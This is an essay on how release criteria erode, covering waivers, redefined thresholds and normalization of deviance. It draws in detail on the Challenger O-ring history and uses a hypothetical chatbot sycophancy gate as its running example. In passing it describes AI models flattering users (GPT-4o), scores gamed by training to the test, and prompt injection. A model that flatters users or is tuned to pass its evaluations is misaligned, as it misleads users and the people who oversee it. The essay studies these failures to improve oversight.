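# How Launch Criteria Erode: Waivers, Redefined Thresholds and Normalization of Deviance, from the Space Shuttle to AI Releases

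## What a launch gate is and how its criteria weaken

A launch gate is a decision point at which a product must meet stated criteria before its maker releases it. NASA held a Flight Readiness Review before each Space Shuttle launch, software companies keep lists of defects that stop a release, and AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before releasing them to the public. A criterion is called blocking if failing to meet it should stop the release. Such criteria often weaken over time even when nobody fakes a result. The best-documented cases come from the Space Shuttle. NASA lost Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each time after years of flying with a fault that the design did not allow.

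### The parts of a gate

Suppose a company worries that its chatbot flatters users by praising their wrong answers. It decides that an update can launch only if the chatbot praises fewer than 2% of wrong answers. That rule is the criterion. To enforce it, the company also needs a measurement, such as 1,000 test questions in which a user proposes a wrong answer, and a grader who marks each reply as flattering or not. The threshold is the value that separates passing from failing, so here 19 flattering replies pass and 20 fail. A decision-maker, perhaps a release manager, must look at the score and allow or refuse the launch. The company also needs a record of the score, the decision, the reasons for it and who made it.

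Real gates often lack some of these parts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed an unusually flattering version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which it released and withdrew within days. Staff ran standard question sets, tried the model by hand, ran safety evaluations and tested the update on a small number of users. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Its published principles for model behaviour discouraged flattery, but no test in the release process measured it, so the company had something like a criterion without a measurement.

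A launch gate can also lack a decision-maker, even when many people sign off. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which examined the second shuttle loss, found that the Flight Readiness Review relied on consensus and signatures from all responsible parties, which in effect made no one accountable.

### Four routes of erosion

Suppose the chatbot company's spring update gives 26 flattering replies out of 1,000, or 2.6%. It also includes a fix customers have been asking for, and the launch date is near.

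The release manager can grant an exception. The company ships the update, records that it failed, and promises a fix within six weeks. The 2% rule still stands, and anyone who reads the record can see that the company set it aside once. The exception does damage later if the six weeks pass without a fix, or if the summer update also fails and its manager cites the spring exception as a precedent. After four or five exceptions, staff plan their releases expecting another.

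The team can also reinterpret the failure. It rereads the 26 replies and concludes that nine were merely polite, which lowers the score to 1.7%, and the update passes. The team may well be right about those nine, but rereading only the failures can only lower the score, and the grader may have missed a dozen flattering replies among the 974 that passed. More boldly, the team may keep the 2.6% score and argue that it is acceptable because flattery about trivia is a matter of tone and harms nobody. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in the years before both shuttle accidents NASA's engineers and managers repeatedly saw evidence that the design was not performing as expected and reinterpreted it as acceptable.

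The company can also redefine the metric or the threshold. It can raise the limit to 3%, count only medical and financial questions, or switch to a new set of 1,000 questions on which the same model scores 1.4%. A higher limit is easier to spot than a new question set, which leaves the limit at 2% but changes what is being measured. Someone who compares this year's 1.4% with last year's 1.9% will then see an improvement that may not exist.

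Tolerated anomalies can accumulate without any test failing. An anomaly is a result or event outside what the design or specification allows. Suppose an update passes with a score of 1.5%, but a tester notices that the chatbot gives in whenever a user repeats a wrong answer three times. An engineer traces this to one faulty training file, corrects the file and closes the report. Two updates later, the chatbot praises a user's plan to skip prescribed medicine, and the engineer again finds a local cause and closes the report. By the end of the year the log contains forty such reports, each with its own explanation, and the next one seems routine.

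In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes the patterns of information that had this effect at NASA. Some signals were mixed, because flights without damage followed a flight with damage, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Others came so often that engineers saw them as routine and took them as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the engineers' past experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to take in ever larger departures from the design.

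All four routes differ from gaming, in which a company tunes the product to the test and leaves the criterion unchanged. Engineers might train the chatbot on questions that resemble the 1,000 until it scores 0.5%, while it still flatters users whose questions look different. The company still enforces the 2% rule, but the score is misleading. In erosion, the score can be accurate, and the company has changed what a given score permits. Fresh, secret questions will expose a gamed score, but they won't stop a company that correctly measures 2.6% from shipping anyway. The distinction is not always clear. A team that tries five question sets and adopts the one with the best result has redefined its metric and come close to gaming it.

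### Normalization of deviance and its rivals

Normalization of deviance is Vaughan's term for the process by which people come to see repeated departures from a standard as normal. She developed it from the Challenger accident, in which rubber seals in a booster rocket failed after engineers had found damage to such seals on earlier flights. Her *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) summarises her reconstruction of NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward, which drew on interviews and an archive of more than 200,000 documents. She concluded that engineers and managers had together developed an understanding of the problem that let them "carry on as if nothing were wrong" despite continuing evidence that something was. The deviance was technical; by her account, staff always followed NASA's rules, and doing so reassured everyone that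 the risk assessments were correct.

Her explanation starts with the engineers closest to the hardware. They worked on an unprecedented, reusable vehicle and expected some damage on every flight, so they did not see an anomaly as a warning in itself. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress frequent and economical flights, and concern about cost and schedule kept the engineers from stopping for the long tests that might have explained the damage. The shuttle had 60 million component parts, so senior reviewers depended on the engineers' own analysis and could challenge only what the engineers presented. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the division of labour conceals the problem even when nobody tries to hide it.

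Later writers sometimes use the term more broadly. Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommends an essay by Johann Rehberger that applies it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI system will read. Willison explains that when organizations get away with ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards, that attitude becomes part of their culture. Vaughan's case is more worrying for someone designing a gate, because NASA's staff followed the protocols, and an auditor who checked only for compliance would have found no violation.

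Vaughan's archival research contradicted a harsher reading of the same history, in which managers knew the risk and traded safety for schedule. On that reading, the shuttle programme needed income from commercial satellites, more flights meant more income, and managers overrode their engineers and broke the rules about reporting safety concerns upward. Researchers on corporate crime call such a manager an "amoral calculator", and Vaughan expected to find one. In *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Columbia Magazine, winter 2025–26), she recalls that the official report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". In the archive she found that the investigating commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used, and NASA's own documents showed that the supposed violations conformed to its rules. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board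 likewise rejected the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent, but NASA's staff, who judged one launch at a time, did not perceive the risk that way.

Organizations do sometimes trade safety for money deliberately. Vaughan cites the memo in which Ford officials weighed the cost of redesigning the Pinto against the expected deaths, valued at $200,000 each, though she thinks the norms of the company and its industry may have made even this look like ordinary business. She also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which the researcher found careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two. This evidence may understate how common such calculation is, because Vaughan is a critic of the calculator theory and people who do calculate have good reason not to leave notes.

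Schedule pressure also plays a role in normalization. Vaughan argues that it shaped choices before any conscious reasoning began. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said more bluntly that NASA was cutting corners, and that the schedule and the thin budget influenced its actions as much as the official definitions of risk did. The two explanations therefore share most of their facts but differ on what the decision-maker believed. At the chatbot company, the score and the signature are consistent with either explanation, but a message in which the release manager admits that the update is harmful and says the date is fixed would point to a deliberate trade-off.

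The old criterion may also have been wrong. The company may have picked 2% in an afternoon, before anyone had studied how flattery affects users. Vaughan acknowledges that engineers of unprecedented systems learn by experience and write rules as they go. Nobody should expect a first guess to last for ever. But normalization feels like learning to the people doing it. Each decision to keep flying the shuttle rested on tests and calculations and seemed logical at the time. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers knew what was happening to the seals and the foam without ever understanding why, and that they treated anomalies that had not ended in catastrophe as data in favour of further flights.

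The kind of evidence therefore matters. If the chatbot company has a new grader mark all 1,000 replies without knowing which ones failed the first time, the score could rise as easily as fall, and a lower score would be a reason to think the first grading was too strict. A year without a scandal is much weaker support, since the harm may be rare or go unreported. Hindsight makes this judgement look easier than it is, because investigators study the organizations whose tolerance ended in disaster, not the companies that relaxed a criterion and turned out to be right. Vaughan notes a similar bias after the loss of Columbia, when people judging NASA's post-Challenger reforms tended to overlook the mistakes those reforms had prevented.

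### Waivers and the burden of proof

Some criteria are mistaken and others do not fit every case, so a gate needs an orderly way to allow exceptions. A waiver is recorded permission to proceed even though the product does not meet a criterion. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) calls requests for such permission "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". NASA's software handbook uses "waiver" only for permission granted after a requirement has come under formal change control, and "deviation" for permission granted earlier. Some waivers replace the original requirement with an alternative, and NASA recognises that newer software tools may reduce the risk a rule addresses without meeting its exact wording.

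What keeps this from becoming a loophole is the amount that the requester has to write down. Under the rules that NASA set in 2021, a request must:

- name the requirement and explain why compliance is impossible or undesirable;
- state how the risk to the public, the crew and the mission will change;
- give the date of eventual compliance, if there is to be any, and describe other ways of managing the risk;
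- include the findings of the project's safety authority;
- where human safety is at stake, include formal agreement from the people who will bear the risk or from their representatives.

The chatbot company could adopt nearly all of this for its 2.6% update. The last item would be hard to apply because millions of users cannot sign.

It also matters who approves a waiver. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, the Columbia accident investigators recommended an independent body responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them, but not for schedule or cost. A waiver granted on these terms is the least damaging way to bypass a criterion, because the failed score, the unchanged rule and the name of the person who accepted the shortfall all stay on file.

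A gate can weaken even when its written parts stay the same, if the burden of proof shifts so that objectors must show a product is unsafe, when before its makers had to show it was safe. This makes little difference when evidence is plentiful, but it can decide the outcome when evidence is missing. Suppose two testers report that a chatbot flatters Spanish speakers far more than English speakers, and the company has test questions only in English. The launch would wait for Spanish data if the makers had to show that the chatbot was safe, but it would go ahead if the testers had to show that it was unsafe.

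This reversal occurred before both shuttle losses. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that during Columbia's last flight, managers required engineers to produce evidence that a debris strike had made the shuttle unsafe. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had faced the same demand. Neither group had good data, because NASA had already classed both problems as minor and had not paid for the tests that would have supplied it.

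Requiring proof that a product is free of all risk would not work either, because nobody can provide it and the company would never release anything. Vaughan suggests that rigorous quantitative analysis suits a decision to launch, but that in unprecedented and uncertain conditions, the observations and intuitions of the people closest to the technology should be enough to hold a launch back. OpenAI moved in this direction in May 2025, when it committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when its trials with users looked good.

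## Challenger: seal damage accepted and a launch constraint waived

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in the right booster, one of the two solid-fuel rockets that helped lift the shuttle. NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known since 1977 that these joints did not behave as designed, and had seen damaged seals since the second shuttle flight in 1981. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the problem through eight years of tests, memos and flight reviews in *An Accident Rooted in History* (1986).

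### The joint and its two seals

Each booster consisted of four stacked steel cases filled with solid fuel. The cases met at connections that engineers called field joints, where a lip on one case (the tang) slotted into a groove on the other (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings ran round each joint, one behind the other, and workers packed putty between the cases to keep burning gas away from the rubber. At ignition, the gas would push on the putty, the putty would compress the air ahead of it, and the air would force the first O-ring, called the primary, into the gap between the metal parts. If the primary failed to seal the gap, the secondary would seal it in the same way. A similar joint, also with two O-rings, attached the nozzle at the bottom of the rocket.

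Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built. The Titan had only one O-ring in each joint, but its insulation fitted so tightly that the ring seldom had to hold back the full pressure. The shuttle's rings had to hold back that pressure with only putty in front of them. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

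In the 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. They expected the pressure to squeeze the tang and clevis together. Instead, the two parts bent away from each other, by as much as 0.052 inch according to Thiokol's supervisor of structures. Engineers named this effect joint rotation. In a firing motor, it loosened the metal's grip on the O-rings during the first milliseconds after ignition, when they had to seal.

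Thiokol's engineers doubted that it would cause serious trouble and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in Alabama that managed the boosters, disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Ray then showed the data to two O-ring manufacturers, and staff at one of them told him that the ring was being used beyond what its makers had intended. NASA fitted larger O-rings and thicker metal shims, and in 1980 told a review committee that the safety factors were adequate.

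### The waiver of March 1983

NASA ranked each shuttle component by what would happen if it failed. As the Rogers Commission explained in *The Silent Safety Program*, Criticality 1 meant a single failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew. Criticality 1R meant the component had a backup, so both parts would have to fail to cause the same loss. In November 1980 NASA classed the field joint as 1R. In the same entry, it acknowledged that nobody could verify the backup once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum pressure, because joint rotation might have lifted the metal away from the secondary ring. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle programme, told investigators that he would have read that wording as Criticality 1.

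After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not count on the secondary ring once the joint had rotated. On 17 December they changed the joint's classification to Criticality 1 and listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew. With that classification, the joint violated a 1977 rule that required nearly every shuttle subsystem to be fail-safe, meaning that it could suffer one failure and the mission could still succeed. NASA could redesign the joint or waive the rule. L. Michael Weeks, a senior headquarters official, signed a waiver on 28 March 1983, and STS-6, the sixth shuttle flight, took off on 4 April.

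Two NASA officials told the Rogers Commission's investigators that the agency had approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection between the waiver and the flight. He recalled that everyone had considered the boosters "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

On paper, the waiver was fairly honest, because it left the fail-safe rule in place and a named official took responsibility for the exception. But the people who approved it did not believe the new classification. Glynn Lunney, then the shuttle programme manager, testified that he had expected two working seals on nearly every flight, and only one if the parts of a particular joint fit badly. Managers at Marshall thought the same. This assumption was not written into the waiver or the Criticality 1 entry, so nobody had to check the fit before each flight. Marshall and Thiokol also kept marking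 most of their problem reports 1R, and the contractor who ran Marshall's tracking system still listed the joint that way five weeks after the accident. For the next three years, managers could officially list the joint as having no backup while still justifying flights on the assumption that it had one.

### How much erosion was acceptable

The first O-ring damage in flight occurred on STS-2 in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. This was the deepest erosion of a field-joint ring on any flight before Challenger's last. A memo reported the damage to NASA's administrator in December 1981, but nobody raised it in the reviews before STS-3. The readiness reviews did not discuss erosion until after the tenth flight, designated 41-B under NASA's new naming system, in February 1984. That flight came back with about 0.04 inch of erosion on one field-joint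 ring and one nozzle ring.

Thiokol blamed the erosion on small holes in the putty, which focused the gas into a jet. Its engineers calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch cut out of it had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch (psi), three times the pressure in the motor. The worst predicted damage was therefore only 0.005 inch, or about 5%, less than the damage the ring had survived. Marshall concluded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and headquarters approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

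This replaced the original design criterion, under which any hot gas on an O-ring was a failure, with one that let a ring lose 0.090 inch and pass. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later described a much wider margin. He told the Rogers Commission that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch missing and that the worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inch, which gave a factor of about two and a half. Alton Keel, a commission official, pointed out that Mulloy's own briefings had compared 0.095 inch, the loss a ring had tolerated in tests, with 0.090 inch, the worst loss possible. Mulloy's larger figure came partly from a later test and partly from using the worst erosion seen so far instead of the worst possible.

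Meanwhile, erosion was becoming more common, probably because of a safety check. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the two O-rings to see whether they held it. At low pressure, the putty could hold the air and hide a faulty primary ring. Higher pressure blew through the putty, so only a sound ring could pass the test, but it also left holes that hot gas could follow at ignition. When technicians tested the nozzle joint at 50 psi, 12% of flights had a damaged ring or gas leaking past one. The figure rose to 56% after NASA raised the pressure to 100 psi in late 1983, and to 88% after the increase to 200 psi in 1985.

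These percentages rest on few flights, since 12% is one flight in eight and 88% is seven in eight. In those years NASA also stopped inspecting O-rings at the launch site, switched to a different putty, reused more of the steel cases and brought in a new contractor to assemble the boosters. The Rogers Commission still thought the leak check was the likely cause, and both Mulloy and a Thiokol engineer testified that they had known it could make erosion more frequent. They had a reason to continue, because a leak check is useless if a faulty ring can pass it. But accepting more erosion in return for a better check made sense only if erosion was harmless, and the evidence for that was the 0.090-inch limit.

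Flight 51-B exceeded the limit in April 1985. When Thiokol took apart its left nozzle joint on 25 June, engineers found that the primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inch and had never sealed. Gas had reached the secondary ring and eroded it by 0.032 inch. By then Thiokol had lowered its worst-case prediction for nozzle joints to 0.070 inch of erosion on the primary ring and 0.004 inch on the secondary. The actual erosion was nearly two and a half times the prediction for the primary ring and eight times the prediction for the secondary. The primary ring's loss also exceeded the 0.125 inch that a ring could lose and still seal in tests.

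Mulloy testified that the 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that sealed, so the calculation did not cover this flight. He concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start, that putty had hidden the fault during a leak check at 100 psi, and that a check at 200 psi would catch any such ring in future. On 2 July he told headquarters that the problem was closed. Jesse Moore, who headed shuttle flights there, believed afterward that the higher pressure would reduce or eliminate the erosion. According to the Rogers Commission, technicians had by then used 200 psi on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded.

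Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the commission, asked Mulloy why he still trusted the calculation for the field joints when it had failed so badly for the nozzle. He answered that the field joints already had the 200 psi check. That check would catch a ring that was defective when workers installed it, but not a sound ring that moved too slowly to close the gap on the day of launch.

### The launch constraint

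Mulloy treated the damage on 51-B as serious. In July 1985 he and Marshall's problem review committee imposed a launch constraint, NASA's term for an open problem that must be addressed before the next flight. A 1980 Marshall letter required engineers either to establish a way of preventing the problem or to have sufficient reason to conclude that it would not happen on the vehicle about to fly. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, starting with 51-F that July.

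Rogers asked Mulloy what a constraint meant. Mulloy said it meant that "we have to address the observations" at the Flight Readiness Review. When Rogers asked whether "address" meant "think about", Mulloy said no, it meant presenting data on whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held.

The 1980 letter required NASA to show that the problem would not happen again, but Mulloy's reading allowed it to recur as long as it looked like earlier cases. Five of those six flights came back with heat damage or erosion in a nozzle joint, which was strong evidence against launching under the written definition but enlarged the experience base under Mulloy's. Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that he had decided on the constraint himself and also had "ultimate responsibility" for the boosters' readiness when he waived it. The constraint covered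 only the nozzle joint, although the field joint had the weaker backup and was the one that failed on Challenger.

### Why senior managers did not know

NASA headquarters was Level I of shuttle management, the programme manager at the Johnson Space Center in Houston was Level II, project offices such as Mulloy's were Level III, and contractors were Level IV. The Rogers Commission found in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* that neither Moore at Level I nor Aldrich at Level II had heard of the constraint or its six waivers when they reviewed Challenger's last flight. NASA's rules required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall had not reported this one. The commission could not find the constraint in any briefing document for a Flight Readiness Review.

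NASA had also made such silence easier in 1983, when Level II approved a change that ended most of the routine problem reports it received from project offices, including those on flight safety and on trends. The safety director at Johnson, who proposed the change, later said he wanted to streamline the system because the old reports were not productive once the shuttle had moved from test flights to regular service. In 1984 and 1985 Marshall sent its monthly list of open problems to many people, but the only recipient at Johnson was a flight control engineer.

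Senior managers heard about the O-rings at the readiness reviews, but in milder terms as the damage became familiar. The table draws on the Rogers Commission's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, which covers the briefings flight by flight.

| Flight | O-ring damage found afterwards | How the next relevant headquarters review dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inch in a field joint | Nobody mentioned it |
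| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 inch in a field joint, 0.039 inch in a nozzle joint | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.028 inch in a field joint, 0.046 inch in a nozzle joint, first soot past a primary ring | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Erosion and soot in two field joints, soot in both nozzle joints | "Acceptable risk because of limited exposure and redundancy" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inch on a nozzle primary ring, 0.032 inch on its secondary | Problem "closed" |
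| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 inch in a nozzle joint | "Within experience base" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 and 0.017 inch in the nozzle joints, soot past one ring | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |

The entry for 51-C relied on redundancy two years after NASA had formally declared that the field joint had none. The last entry makes sense only if "anomaly" had come to mean a result outside previous experience rather than one outside the design. Aldrich confirmed this change when he searched the files after the accident. He testified that the booster project had not considered erosion an anomaly, so nobody had logged it and no anomaly report had passed from one flight to the next.

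The constraint then disappeared from the tracking system. In December 1985 someone at Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for six months or more. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the request to close the O-ring problems although his company was still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, clerks marked the problem closed. Mulloy and a colleague testified that this was a mistake and that they had rejected Thiokol's request. But the system prompted reviewers only about open problems, so nobody raised the constraint at the readiness reviews for Challenger. Mulloy maintained that he had waived it for that flight too, but the commission found no record of a seventh waiver.

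Headquarters knew more about the damage itself. On 19 August 1985, managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed officials there on every case of erosion so far. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Rogers Commission judged that this history was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) went further and rejected poor communication as the underlying cause. It argued that information about the joint had reached every level of management, and that the fundamental failure was years of poor technical decisions by people who had that information. Both bodies can be right, since headquarters knew about the erosion but did not know that Marshall had classed it as a reason to stop flying.

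### The cold and the teleconference

Flight 51-C launched in January 1985 after several freezing nights. Its O-rings were at 53°F, colder than on any earlier launch. Soot had blown past the primary rings in two field joints, and in one of them the grease behind the ring was black around almost a third of the joint. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made this more likely, that the next flight could behave the same way, and that the condition is "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy took an 18-page analysis to one of Marshall's reviews. Nine days later, headquarters received a one-page chart that left out temperature.

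Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. Thiokol estimated that the secondary ring had only a slight chance of sealing later than a third of a second after ignition.

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at Kennedy Space Center might fall to 18°F overnight. That evening they held a teleconference with managers at Marshall and Kennedy. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, said that using a cold O-ring was like trying to plug a crack with a brick instead of a sponge. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had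 flown.

The managers at Marshall had real objections. Flight 61-A had launched at 75°F and soot had got past its O-rings too, so cold was evidently not the only cause. When they asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Mulloy cited two tests in which O-rings had sealed at 30°F, although he later agreed that these had used a test device rather than a real joint. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a temperature limit for the joint on the eve of a launch, after 24 shuttle flights without one. He said that a limit of 53°F might force NASA to wait until April to launch.

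Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, thought a temperature limit already existed, because he understood that NASA had qualified the motor for 40 to 90°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F figure applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F. Under that reading, the booster could meet its temperature requirement even if its seals froze. McDonald called the reading "asinine", because that much fuel would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero.

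The engineers had the data to answer the request for a number, but nobody had compared the flights with O-ring damage to those without it. The managers looked only at the damaged flights, which had launched in both warm and cold temperatures. The Rogers Commission later added the undamaged flights. Three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had heat damage in the field joints, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. The comparison could not have predicted what would happen at 31°F, the joint's calculated temperature at launch, but it would have supported Boisjoly's claim that cold mattered.

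George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that Thiokol's recommendation appalled him, though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer and took half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague went on objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided among themselves to recommend launch. Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind:

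> We had to prove to them that we weren't ready

He added that until then Thiokol had always had to prove that the motor would work. Without noticing, he had accepted the reverse burden of proving that it would fail, and he could not do so.

Around 11:30 that night Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area but did not mention the O-rings. He told the Rogers Commission that the launch broke no formal criterion and needed no waiver, so the matter could be decided at his level. If NASA had adopted a temperature limit for the joint, Mulloy would have needed someone's permission to ignore it. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of such a limit.

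### Feynman on damage as a safety margin

Before the last flight, officials had noted that erosion on 51-C went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He imagined a bridge designed to carry three times its expected load. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the ordinary load, the bridge has no safety factor left, even though it is still standing. A safety factor covers unexpected loads and hidden flaws in a structure that otherwise works as planned. The booster's designers had planned for no erosion, so its appearance meant that they did not understand the joint and could not predict how deep the next erosion would go.

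Feynman also examined the calculation behind the predictions. Thiokol's engineers had assumed that the rubber eroded in proportion to the heat of the gas raised to the power 0.58, an exponent they got by fitting a line to data on a similar material. Some of those data points were twice the fitted value and others were half, so erosion of twice the predicted 0.090 inch would not have been surprising. That would be 0.180 inch, far beyond the 0.095 inch that supposedly provided the margin. Feynman saw little wrong with making such a model, but he objected to "believing the answer".

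He found the same weakening of criteria in the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure, and it later applied the rule to single components. After finding cracks in turbine blades at 1,375 seconds of running, NASA made that time the limit, which eliminated the factor of two. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, not a crack, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

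Feynman conceded that the argument about cracked turbine blades might be correct if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to find them. Engineers can accept damage safely when they know what causes it and how fast it grows. NASA did not know enough about either the blades or the seals to treat the damage it tolerated as a safety margin. Its evidence was three engines that had run for a long time with cracked blades, and a curve fitted to seal erosion that varied from flight to flight for reasons nobody understood.

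### Vaughan's cycle

Feynman showed that the reasoning was bad. Vaughan wanted to know why competent engineers had found it convincing for so long. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that came out of her archival research, she identified a sequence of five steps that the people responsible for the boosters went through again and again:

1. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, such as a burnt O-ring.
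2. They officially acknowledge that the risk has increased.
3. They review the evidence.
4. They officially accept the risk, and the deviation becomes normal.
5. NASA launches the shuttle.

Engineers then judged each new instance of damage against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, called the first acceptance the critical decision, because the engineers had expected no damage, found some, and accepted it. No later decision seemed like a large step, and the participants recognised the direction they had taken only in hindsight.

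The events after 41-B fit this sequence closely. Thiokol filed a report on the burnt ring, its engineers produced the 0.090-inch limit, headquarters accepted some erosion, and the next flight came back with 0.034 inch of erosion, which now counted as normal. The launch constraint also fits, as the second step in another round of the sequence. The people who imposed it expected to review the evidence and fly, though from outside it looks like a measure to hold back launches.

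The sequence fits the beginning and end of this history less well. Nobody raised the STS-2 damage at the next readiness review, so it was first accepted with little of the official acknowledgement that Vaughan describes. By late 1985 reviewers were also skipping steps. They classed new erosion as within past experience and did hardly any new analysis, and the final review before Challenger's last launch recorded no anomalies from an earlier flight that had suffered erosion.

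### Pressure and personal responsibility

The Rogers Commission gave a harsher account than Vaughan later would. It concluded that NASA had accepted growing risk because it "got away with it last time", and that waiving launch constraints appeared to have compromised flight safety. It found that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems that they should have reported upward. In its view, Thiokol's management overruled the company's engineers the night before the launch, at Marshall's urging, to satisfy a major customer.

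Vaughan concluded instead that the accident was a mistake without misconduct. Her most persuasive evidence is that the engineers who protested on 27 January had themselves assessed the risk in earlier years and repeatedly recommended flying. She also found that some engineers favoured the launch, although the commission called only opponents to testify, and that all but two thought Thiokol's analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade anyone. Boisjoly swore that nobody at Thiokol outside management had spoken for launching, but some engineers may have kept quiet in the meeting and disagreed afterwards. Vaughan also noted that if NASA's managers had believed the morning was unsafe, they could have launched on the afternoon of the same day, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. This is evidence against the view that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, because a few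 hours' delay would have mattered little to them.

Her claim that NASA's managers followed every launch rule is harder to accept. The Rogers Commission cited a paragraph that required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, which Marshall had not done. But the commission also found that NASA's reporting requirements were scattered across many documents, and that people disagreed about which applied. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought that Mulloy's superior may have broken another policy by not telling headquarters about the teleconference.

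The committee also put more weight on schedule pressure. It concluded that NASA's push to reach 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches. It blamed Congress and the White House as well as NASA for the target, an admission made somewhat more credible by the committee's own role in approving the shuttle's funding. Vaughan acknowledges the pressure too. By her account, engineers could not hold up the schedule on a hunch once they had figures showing that a flight was safe.

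In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a hostile review of Vaughan's book, Allinson (1998) objected that this explanation excuses individuals. He argued that senior officials had chosen to cut safety staff and testing, and that nobody forced NASA to pick Thiokol, whose proposal ranked last of four on design. He granted that the middle managers broke no reporting rule the night before the launch, but thought that an urgent danger obliged them to go beyond the rules.

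Part of his case is circular, because he infers from the decision to launch that NASA did not put safety first, then uses that to explain the launch. He also takes "mistake" to mean something trivial, which is not how Vaughan uses it. But he is right that explaining how a belief formed does not settle whether the people who held it should have questioned it. Mulloy had a written definition of a launch constraint, and he did not need hindsight to see that the recurring damage conflicted with it.

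Allinson's strongest complaint is that nobody told the crew about the engineers' warnings. NASA had called the erosion an acceptable risk without asking the people who would bear it. After the accident, John Young, the chief of the astronaut office, wrote of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about".

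## Columbia: foam strikes reclassified as a maintenance matter

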